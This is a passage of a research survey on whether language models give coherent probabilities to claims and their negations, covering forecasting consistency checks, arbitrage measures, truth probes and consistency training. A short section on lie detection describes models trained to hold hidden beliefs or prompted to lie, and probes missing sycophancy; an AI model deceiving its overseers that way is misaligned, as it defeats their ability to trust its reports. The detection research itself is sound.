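The sum also seemed to depend on whether the claim was true. Imel and Qi tested Qwen3-4B on 48 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed, along with written negations. The probabilities summed to 1.35 on average for claims the fact-checkers had supported and 1.02 for claims they had refuted. The refuted average was close to one only because sums that were too high and too low nearly canceled; individual sums differed from one by 0.29 on average. Some of the negations also changed the tense or strength of the original claim, so part of the mismatch may be legitimate.

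### Tying the number to the statement

A model can also report a sensible probability for the wrong statement. For example, when asked how strongly it supports "It is not the case that the patient should receive antibiotics", it might reply "80" when 80 is its level of support for giving them. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) tested whether clearer instructions reduce such errors, using 12 scenarios in fields such as medicine, law and engineering. Each negation was formed by putting "It is not the case that" before the original statement.

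In the first version, the model entered a number from 0 to 100 in a field called "support_probability". The second version renamed the field "p_target_true" and defined the number as the probability that the exact statement was true. It also included an instruction to score the negated statement itself if the statement began with "It is not the case that". Guo and Cui call this target binding.

The error is |p(claim) + p(negation) − 100|, calculated from the average of three answers to each question and then averaged over two versions of the case with different evidence. With target binding, the error dropped noticeably in Gemma 3-12B and slightly in Qwen3-8B. Llama 3.1-8B had the largest error under both instructions.

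Under the first instruction, new evidence moved Gemma's answers about the negated statements in the wrong direction on average, which suggests it was still scoring the original statements. With target binding, the answers moved in the right direction on average. Some of Gemma's apparent incoherence therefore probably came from scoring the wrong statement.

Llama's problem may be partly noise. On the larger set of 36 scenarios from which the 12 came, the probabilities it gave across three runs of the same prompt typically had a standard deviation of 11.55 points, whereas Gemma's and Qwen's typically didn't vary at all. Variation of that size would by itself produce an average error of about 7.5 points, even after averaging three answers to each question, and target binding can't remove that error.

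These instructions would be easy to use in the hospital case. A tester could ask for the probability that the exact statement "It is not the case that the hospital may override the refusal" is true, and specify that 0 means accepting that the hospital may override it. If a model still gave both statements high probabilities, a misunderstanding of the question would be a less likely explanation.

### "Likely" and "unlikely"

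Models often express probability in words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what number from 0 to 100 each of 11 such expressions stands for. They asked each model about one expression at a time, ten times each, and compared the averages with those from 20 studies of people. The table shows the sum for each pair of opposites.

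| Pair | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| very unlikely / very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| unlikely / likely | 95.7 | 85 |
| improbable / probable | 91.3 | 84 |

The models' pairs sum closer to 100 than people's do because models give most of these words higher numbers. Individual models vary considerably, with standard deviations of 5.4 points for "unlikely" and "likely" and 6.9 for "improbable" and "probable".

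"Likely" and "unlikely" are contraries, so no rule of probability requires the percentages they stand for to sum to 100. A speaker can consistently use "unlikely" for chances around 15% and "likely" for chances around 70%. These sum to 85 because the two words are not symmetric around 50%. Petridis and colleagues treat a sum below 100 as a failure of complementarity. They call it subadditivity, although support theory uses that term for sums above 100.

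Converting probability words into numbers can mislead a tester. Suppose a model sensibly calls rain "unlikely" and a dry day "likely". A tester who replaces each word with the average probability people assign to it would record a sum deviation of −0.15 that comes entirely from the conversion.

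## Incoherent forecasts, betting losses and accuracy

Forecasting is a good test of whether incoherence is a sign of error, because the outcomes usually become known. Researchers can measure how coherent a model's forecasts are before the events happen, then compare that with how accurate they turn out to be.

### What a mismatch proves in advance

Fluri and colleagues' consistency checks can prove that at least one answer is wrong, but not that the answers are right.

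If a model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.6, they can't both be right, whatever the weather does, because the two should sum to 1. An outcome alone may not show that a forecast was wrong. If the model gives rain a probability of 0.7 and the day stays dry, 0.7 may still have been the right forecast.

Forecasts that affect their own outcomes are an exception. A forecast that a bank will probably fail could cause a run that makes it fail, while a forecast that it will probably survive could keep depositors calm. Either forecast might be right if people heard it, even though the two conflict. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't handle such cases.

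A 2023 study tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 175 negation pairs about events that would resolve in 2025 or later. One pair asked whether women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035, and whether they will make up half or less. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers took the median of several runs. The sum of GPT-3.5 Turbo's two probabilities differed from one by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of pairs, and by 0.34 on average. GPT-4's sum differed by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs, and by 0.10 on average.

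Many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's largest mismatches occurred because it overlooked the word "not", or because it reasoned about the right question and then reported the probability of the opposite event. GPT-4 handled the negations correctly, so its mismatches need another explanation. Both models often gave multiples of 5%, but this rounding is too small to explain much of the mismatch.

The size of a mismatch also sets a minimum for the error. Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. In the rain example, the model has in effect given rain both 0.7 and 0.4. The table compares those two forecasts with their average, 0.55.

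| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Brier score of 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| Brier score of 0.55 | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| Saving | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The error falls by the same amount in both columns, the square of half the sum deviation, so this part of the model's error can be calculated before the outcome is known. It is usually small, because a deviation of 0.1 adds only 0.0025. Experiments are needed to determine whether a mismatch is related to the rest of the error.

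### Negated questions and the arbitrage measure

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated this kind of test. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. The questions resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. Because news articles mostly report events that happened, they also used a model to change details, such as the company or country, and create questions whose answer could easily be "no".

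Each question has a title and a paragraph of criteria for resolving "yes". GPT-4o wrote the negated versions, and a second model call rejected a pair if the new criteria did not negate the original ones. This check matters because the criteria can be intricate. In one question, SpaceX counts as having landed people on Mars only if someone arrives alive and then goes outside, so the negated question must resolve "yes" if the crew lands safely but stays in the craft.

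Paleka and colleagues measure a mismatch by how much an arbitrageur, a trader who looks for risk-free profits, could earn from it. If the model's prices never changed, the arbitrageur could repeat the same bets forever and make unlimited money. They therefore assume a market in which each trade moves the price. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

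For the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6, the arbitrageur does best by moving the price of rain to 0.555 and the price of no rain to 0.445.

| Trade | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, from 0.7 to 0.555 | −0.2321 | +0.3943 |
| No rain, from 0.6 to 0.445 | +0.3275 | −0.2989 |
| Total | +0.0954 | +0.0954 |

The profit is 0.0954 either way. In general, if the model gives p to a claim and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

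−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The profit is zero when p + q = 1. Unlike the sum deviation, it is larger for the same mismatch when the probabilities are extreme. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 yield about 0.010, while forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 yield about 0.057, although both sums are 0.1 away from 1. Paleka and colleagues count a pair as a failure if the profit is at least 0.01. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the negation pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news.

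### The largest guaranteed profit

A model can be coherent on every negation pair and still be open to a sure loss on other combinations of bets. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) look for the most profitable combination of bets across a whole set of events. They limit the total stake to 1 and use linear programming to maximize the profit in the worst outcome.

Suppose the forecasts are 0.7 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. The arbitrageur sells half a bet on each, receives 0.65, pays out 0.5 whether or not it rains, and keeps 0.15. For a claim and its negation, this profit is always half the sum deviation. It also equals the smallest change that repairs the forecasts, because lowering each by 0.15 makes them sum to one.

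Their experiment used stock prices. A model saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for the next day's return, which was divided into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and the certain one, and the researchers asked about each event in a separate session. They could then check the probabilities of seven pairs of complements, as well as other sums. In one case GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave 0.4000 to a small fall and 0.3833 to a small rise, which sum to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to "one or the other". An arbitrageur who splits the stake equally over three bets gains a third of the gap, about 0.011.

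That was an unusually bad case for this model. Its average profit across 100 combinations of stock and date was 0.0021, the lowest of the 15 models tested. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199.

#### More links between events

Adding events can never lower the largest guaranteed profit, because the arbitrageur can ignore the new bets. A larger set could therefore show a higher profit only because it has more questions. Andrews and Sarkar controlled for this by comparing sets of equal size. In one set, the model gave probabilities for a large fall in one stock together with each of the four possible results for a second stock. Those four must sum to the probability of the large fall, which adds an equation that the model's separate answers have to satisfy. In the comparison set, the four joint events belonged to different sums, so no sum was complete. The complete sum raised the average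 profit by 0.00097. In a similar comparison across two days, the increase was 0.0021.

#### Irrelevant details

Incoherence also rose, sometimes tenfold, when the prompt included a note from the user that should not have affected the forecast. Mentioning a morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% raised it. The largest effects came from two notes, one saying that the user felt optimistic and the other giving the user's gut estimate of around 70%.

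The gut-feeling note suggests how this could happen. It doesn't name an event, so it applies to whichever one the question is about. If it pulls the probability of a rise toward 70% in one session and the probability of no rise toward 70% in another, the two will sum to more than one. Under this explanation, which Andrews and Sarkar did not test, the note would act much like a yes-bias.

Random variation is not the main cause of this model's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical across five runs. Asking about an event and its complement in one prompt lowered the profit, and asking about all 14 events together reduced it almost to zero, so the model could produce coherent numbers when asked about the whole set at once.

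The method can be used without knowing the outcomes, so the researchers also applied it to forecasts of daily returns two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, about four times the next-day figure. The distant forecasts therefore contain more provable error, but the distance may not be the cause, because those prompts were also more complicated.

### Are more coherent models more accurate?

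Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a model can be well calibrated on plain questions yet contradict itself on negated ones, as Li and colleagues point out. But coherence and accuracy could still be correlated in practice. Paleka and colleagues compared up to 15 forecasters, built from eight models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5. The table shows the correlation between a forecaster's average arbitrage profit and its Brier score. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

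| Check | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check requires the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. Scores on this check tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. The negation check predicted accuracy little better than the knowledge exam did on one set. On the other, better negation scores went with worse accuracy, although with so few forecasters the correlation of −0.36 could be chance. Negation scores were therefore a poor guide to which model forecast best.

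Andrews and Sarkar found a much stronger link, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score across their 15 models. Their measure combines negation with every other relation among the 14 events, so it doesn't show how well negation pairs alone would have predicted the Brier score.

Their subject may also have made the link between incoherence and inaccuracy unusually strong. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only how often each range occurs would score about 0.205 on the 14 events. The models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so even the best gained little beyond base rates. When so little is predictable, straying from the base rate mostly adds error, so scattered answers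 are both incoherent and inaccurate. On elections or wars, where some forecasters know far more than others, a well-informed model could be somewhat incoherent and still beat a coherent but ignorant one.

### Does a mismatch mark a bad answer?

Correlations across models can help someone choose a model, but not decide which of its answers to distrust. The best evidence on individual answers comes from Potash, who tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability. The law requires a model's direct answer to match the one implied by its answers about the parts, as in the earlier example of a careful or careless news source. Potash could check the answers without waiting for outcomes, because the way the questions were built determined the correct probabilities.

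The table shows the average gap between the two answers and the average error of the direct answer, both in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Gap | Error | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
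| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

The largest gap is about 4.5 times the smallest. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps. The two most coherent models reasoned least, but they differ from the others in many ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. Answers to the wordings that drew more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent in any of the seven models.

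Those repeated wordings also separate unstable answers from lasting contradictions. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's gap varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would shrink it. More of Gemini's gap persisted across Potash's wordings.

Within every model, answers with larger gaps were less accurate, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1, though the two most coherent models had only a few gaps that large. Part of this relationship is unavoidable, because two answers to the same question can't both be close to the truth if they are far apart. A negation mismatch guarantees a minimum error for the same reason.

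A gap also doesn't show which answer to replace. Where the gap was above 0.5, the answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% for Haiku.

This evidence supports using incoherence to flag doubtful answers, but it comes from the total-probability test rather than from negation. The same seven models gave a claim and its negation probabilities that almost always summed to one, so a negation test would have missed most of the bad answers that the total-probability test caught. None of these studies appears to report whether a model's forecasts with the largest negation mismatches were also its least accurate. For a single negation pair, a mismatch firmly establishes only a minimum error, which follows from the arithmetic.

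### Making forecasts consistent

If incoherence caused much of the error, removing it should improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o mini. For each news question, they also asked the model the negated question, then moved the forecast to the consistent price that an arbitrageur would choose, such as 0.555 in the rain example. They repeated the procedure up to four times. One round isn't enough, because adjusting the negated forecast requires negating the negated question, and the resulting question may differ slightly from the original.

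The share of negation pairs that failed dropped from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.204 after one round and was 0.201 after four. The average violation of the conditional check rose from 0.062 to 0.131.

This is consistent with the guaranteed saving described earlier, which applies to the average over both questions in a pair. The Brier score here covers only the original questions. If it rains, lowering the forecast of rain from 0.7 to 0.55 makes it worse, while the forecast of no rain improves. Adjusting the original forecast helps only if the forecast for the negated question contains useful information. The same procedure with paraphrases instead of negations improved the Brier score to about 0.175, which suggests that GPT-4o mini's answers to negated questions were the weak point.

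Prompting had equally narrow effects in Fluri and colleagues' study. They told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and make the two probabilities sum to one. The share of question pairs that missed that sum by a wide margin fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large inconsistencies between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Violations of Bayes' rule, which links two conditional probabilities, rose from 58.8% to 68.6%, but that change is too small to mean much with 51 test cases.

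*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method that improved both consistency and accuracy. The researchers started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. For each question, they generated its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of broader and narrower versions. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the forecasts in a group and GPT-5.1's reasoning for each, then revise the forecasts.

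The table compares this adjustment with others applied to the same forecasts, on questions published after the smaller model's release. The last column combines violations on negation pairs and on sets of alternatives.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −42% |
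| Shift to a consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every violation did less for accuracy than asking ten times, and one of them made the forecasts worse. Without GPT-5.1's reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps because, unlike the numbers alone, it shows why two forecasts disagree. For example, one search may have found a news report that the other missed. The training also directly rewarded accuracy on past questions, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to consistency.

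## Using the negation rule to read and train models

Researchers can adjust a model's forecasts to be consistent after it has answered, but they have also applied the complement rule earlier, to the model's internal states and training. They hope that a model's internal states contain better judgments than its written answers, and that the rule can help find those judgments or get the model to express them.

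Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a long list of numbers, called activations or embeddings. A probe is a small formula, trained separately from the model, that turns these numbers into a prediction, such as the probability that a sentence is true. Training a probe to predict truth usually requires statements that people have labeled true or false.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

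Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with the negation rule. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives the first text a probability p⁺ of being true and the second a probability p⁻. Exactly one of the texts is true, so the probabilities should sum to one, and CCS penalizes the square of the sum deviation:

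(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)².

A probe could avoid this penalty by answering 0.5 every time, so CCS adds the square of the smaller probability:

min(p⁺, p⁻)².

This confidence penalty would not work alone either, because a probe could avoid it by giving both texts a probability of zero. Training therefore minimizes the sum of the two penalties, averaged over all pairs.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency penalty | Confidence penalty | Total |
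|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows have the same total, so the objective scores a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood equally. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so accuracy could not fall below 50%. The objective also penalizes the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4, which pushes the probe toward certainty. A CCS probability therefore doesn't measure how confident the model is.

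Before training the probe, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activations of the "yes" texts from the activations of each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts. Otherwise the probe could keep both penalties low just by detecting the last word.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their bias toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In one model, UnifiedQA, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the written answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that information about the right answer can remain in the activations when the output is wrong.

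### Features that pass without being true

The case for CCS requires that few features other than truth have this structure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes/no feature of the questions has it. If the questions are divided into two groups, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question in one group, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every question in the other. Each pair then sums to one with full confidence, so both penalties are zero, however the questions are divided.

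The proof shows only that such probes exist, so training might still favor probes that track truth. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether film reviews were positive. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, CCS then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of its 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values, produced a probe that identified the added word perfectly.

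In a more realistic version of the experiment, the prompts described Alice, an expert whom everyone agrees with, and gave her opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A probe trained on ethics cases that quote a doctor's view could fail in the same way, by predicting what the doctor thinks.

The negation rule may also have contributed little to the original success of CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis of the data from Burns and colleagues in which a standard method with no penalty for incoherence was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. That method finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most.

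In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested probes on sentences containing "not". They first trained probes on labeled statements, using the activations of a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

| Test statements and training | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, after training on other topics | 81–83% | 72–77% |
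| Negated statements, after training on plain statements about other topics | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training that added their plain versions and negations from the other column's topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored "not" would score about 18% on negated facts. The probes scored 37% to 41%, between that and chance, so they responded to negation but did not handle it correctly.

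Levinstein and Herrmann then trained CCS probes on plain statements and their negations. The penalties were low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the final layer, the average output was 0.97 for plain statements and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. The probe had mostly learned to detect "not", even though the researchers had subtracted the averages. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once this subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

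Better normalization might stop a probe from detecting the word "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence can't single out truth even then. For example, a probe might track what most people believe, which is as consistent under negation as truth is wherever most people accept either a claim or its denial.

### Truth and sentence polarity

In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explain why probes trained on plain statements fail on negated ones. They find that two directions in a model's activations separate true from false statements. Each direction is a weighted sum of the activations that gives every statement a score. One direction gives true statements higher scores than false ones, whether the statements are plain or negated. The other does the same for plain statements but reverses the order for negated ones. The table uses simplified scores of +1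 and −1.

| Statement | Truth | Polarity-sensitive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is the capital of Germany | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of Germany | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The two directions agree on every plain statement, so training a probe only on plain statements doesn't determine how much it relies on each direction. If it relies on both equally, it can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If it relies more on the polarity-sensitive direction, it tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true, which would explain accuracy below 50%.

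Training on labeled statements of both kinds lets a probe separate the directions. In tests where a model produced lies in realistic scenarios, *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy for this method, 79% for an ordinary labeled probe and 73% for CCS. The gain came from labels and a better choice of training sentences, so it isn't evidence that the negation rule can find truth without labels. Bürger also accepts that the truth direction might be a combination of other features that happen to coincide with truth in the tests.

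Later results give more reason for caution. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that directions separating right from wrong answers on one task fail to transfer to others. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis et al., 2026) found that the directions vary with the layer, the task's type and difficulty, and the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some directions are general and others specific to a domain. Probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, and vice versa, but training on all the domains together produced a general direction.

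Deliberate deception is even harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that were trained to hold hidden beliefs but revealed them in their written reasoning. Detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A detector that read the written reasoning scored 82% on a measure that weights lies and honest answers equally, but the selection of models favored it. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

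### Harmful claims and their negations

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to statements closer to moral judgment. They paired harmful claims, such as stereotypes, with safe ones and trained probes on 16 models. In one dataset, each statement was the direct negation of its partner. "Not" appeared about equally often in the harmful and the safe statements, so a probe could not separate them by detecting that word.

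Their contradiction index estimates how often a probe would endorse both statements or reject both. If the probe gives the safe statement a probability a and the harmful one b, and its "yes" and "no" scores sum to one, the index is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average in the larger models, compared with 0.07 for switching between negated and reworded pairs. The probes were therefore responding to more than sentence structure. Instruction-trained models generally had lower indices.

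However, the index doesn't separate contradiction from uncertainty. In layers of the larger models where a probe distinguished harmful from safe statements at least 75% of the time, the median index was 0.41. A perfectly coherent probe that gave one statement 0.71 and the other 0.29 would also score 0.41. The sum deviation would distinguish contradiction from uncertainty.

### Recovering the probabilities of dice rolls

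Dice have known probabilities, so questions about them can test a model's accuracy as well as its coherence. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma 2-9B for the probability of events such as rolling a 5 on a six-sided die, and of their complements, such as rolling any other number. They used 1,728 questions and their complements for training, and another 480 for testing.

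The method uses neither the true probabilities nor the model's answers. A small network compresses each question's embedding into ten numbers and learns to reconstruct the embedding from them. It must also predict the complementary question's embedding from the same ten numbers with only the first number's sign reversed. The first number should then capture whatever reverses between an event and its complement.

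Zhu and colleagues interpret it as the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.7 has log-odds of about 0.85, and reversing the sign gives −0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Reversing the sign always produces two probabilities that sum to one. In the test, each question's probability comes from its own embedding, so the sum can differ slightly from one.

The table shows the results on the test questions. The error is the average squared gap from the true probability.

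| Method | Mean absolute sum deviation | Correlation with truth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked separately, no reasoning | 0.137 | 0.73 | 0.093 |
| The same answers, rescaled to sum to one | 0.002 | 0.71 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.73 | 0.101 |
| Asked together, with reasoning | about 0 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

Recovering probabilities from the embeddings removed most of the incoherence but did not improve accuracy. Simple rescaling gave similar results. In Llama 3.1-8B, where Zhu and colleagues used the training questions, the embedding method reduced the mean absolute sum deviation from 0.24 to 0.07, while the error rose from 0.097 to 0.113.

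Embeddings from earlier layers of Gemma show even more clearly that coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. At layer 25 and the earlier layers tested, the recovered probabilities stayed coherent but correlated negatively with the truth. Layer 10 was the most coherent of the nine layers tested, with a mean deviation of 0.014, but its correlation with the truth was −0.47. Like CCS, the method can get the direction backwards, because the complement rule doesn't determine which sign of the first number means "likely".

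Asking about both events in one prompt and letting the model reason was the only change that clearly improved both coherence and accuracy. The experiment changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Sharing a prompt may explain most of the gain in coherence, since the model can subtract its first answer from 1. Reasoning is more likely to explain the gain in accuracy, because working out a dice probability takes several steps and the original prompt asked for an intuitive answer. Moral questions involve less calculation, though reasoning also reduced the largest answer biases in Huang's experiments.

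### Separating a judgment from its expression

When a model says "yes" to both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?", it may have changed its assessment, or kept the same one and expressed it wrongly. In October 2026, Jang, Lee and colleagues looked for the difference between these two cases in models' final-layer activations (*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*). The models first answered questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, then judged their own answers.

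Jang and colleagues used labels to train a probe on activations from the "correct?" question. They then gave each model the same material under different instructions and subtracted one set of activations from the other to isolate the effect of the instruction. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, typically eight, which they call the expression subspace. They removed the probe's dependence on those directions and kept the rest.

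The researchers found the subspace without labels, although the original probe needed them. They also used questions other than the one under test. For "incorrect?", these were negated questions from two other tasks, judging whether a conclusion follows from a premise and judging whether a reply is safe.

The table shows how often a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a correct answer, above a randomly chosen negative one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

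| Question | Model's own answer | Original probe | Probe without the subspace | Probe trained on this question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct?" | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| "Incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 |
| Does the conclusion follow? (negated) | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| Is the reply safe? (negated) | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.891 | 0.881 |

The original probe apparently relied partly on the upcoming answer word. With Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, its score under "incorrect?" was 0.174, so it ranked most pairs backwards. This would happen if it had learned to detect an upcoming "yes", which means the opposite once the question is negated. Removing the subspace raised the score to 0.829. Halfway through the models' layers, the original probe worked about equally well for both questions, and the gap appeared only in later layers.

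#### Cases where the two answers contradict

In the most relevant test for negation pairs, Jang and colleagues trained a probe on each model's own answers to "correct?" rather than on an answer key, removed the expression subspace, and applied the probe to activations from "incorrect?". It predicted the judgment the model had expressed under "correct?" with a median score of 0.92, and the one under "incorrect?" with only 0.68. When the two judgments contradicted each other, the probe still predicted the "correct?" judgment with a score of 0.95. If negation had changed the model's assessment, the probe should have predicted the new answer.

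This is good evidence that much of the incoherence in these models arises when they turn an assessment into a word, but weaker evidence that they hold a settled judgment. The probe may rely partly on clues in the proposed answer that are present whatever the question is. A probe trained on activations from before the model saw any question about correctness scored 0.741, compared with 0.812 afterward.

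A probe can also extract information that the model doesn't use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who forecasts stock prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them. Jang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by adding the probe's direction to the activations. Moving from the lowest to the highest dose raised the rate of "correct" verdicts by 9.3 percentage points, while random directions had almost no effect on the models' preference between the two answers. The models therefore use some of the information, but because the effect was modest, it is unclear how much.

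The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters and answered questions with known answers. In a similar experiment on the hospital case, researchers could train the probe on a model's answers to "permissible?" and apply it to activations from "impermissible?". This would show whether both answers come from the same assessment, but not whether that assessment is sound.

### Training for consistency

Researchers can also directly train a model to obey logical rules. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) gave models a limited set of facts and rules and penalized answers that contradicted them.

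One common penalty of this kind treats a model's probabilities as independent draws and takes minus the logarithm of the chance that the draws satisfy the rule. If a model gives a claim p and its negation q, the chance of exactly one "yes" is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

For 0.7 and 0.6 this is 0.46, and the penalty is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78. The penalty is zero when either statement gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the negation rule alone again doesn't determine which statement is true. Training on external facts can settle that, but it also supplies correct answers, which makes it harder to attribute any gain in accuracy to consistency.

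Calanzone and colleagues report that their training made models more consistent than earlier methods did, and that it could combine several rules at once. Consistency also improved on unfamiliar facts similar in meaning to those in the training set. This transfer is useful but limited, and it gives little reason to expect consistent answers about what is permissible. Negation training can fail to transfer even between sentence types. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that a model trained on negations of whole clauses did poorly on negations of part of a clause.

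### Why training weakens the test

Passing a negation test is weaker evidence that a model has a settled judgment if the model was trained on such tests. This is an argument, not an experimental finding. A pass is informative only to the extent that models with a settled judgment pass more often than models without one, and training can teach models without one to pass just as often.

Suppose half of all models have a settled judgment on some topic. Without special training, 90% of those models pass the test, and so do 30% of the others. Among the models that pass, 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, have a settled judgment. If training raises the pass rates to 98% and 93%, that share drops to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.93), or about 51%. Passing is then almost no evidence of a settled judgment, even if the training did no harm.

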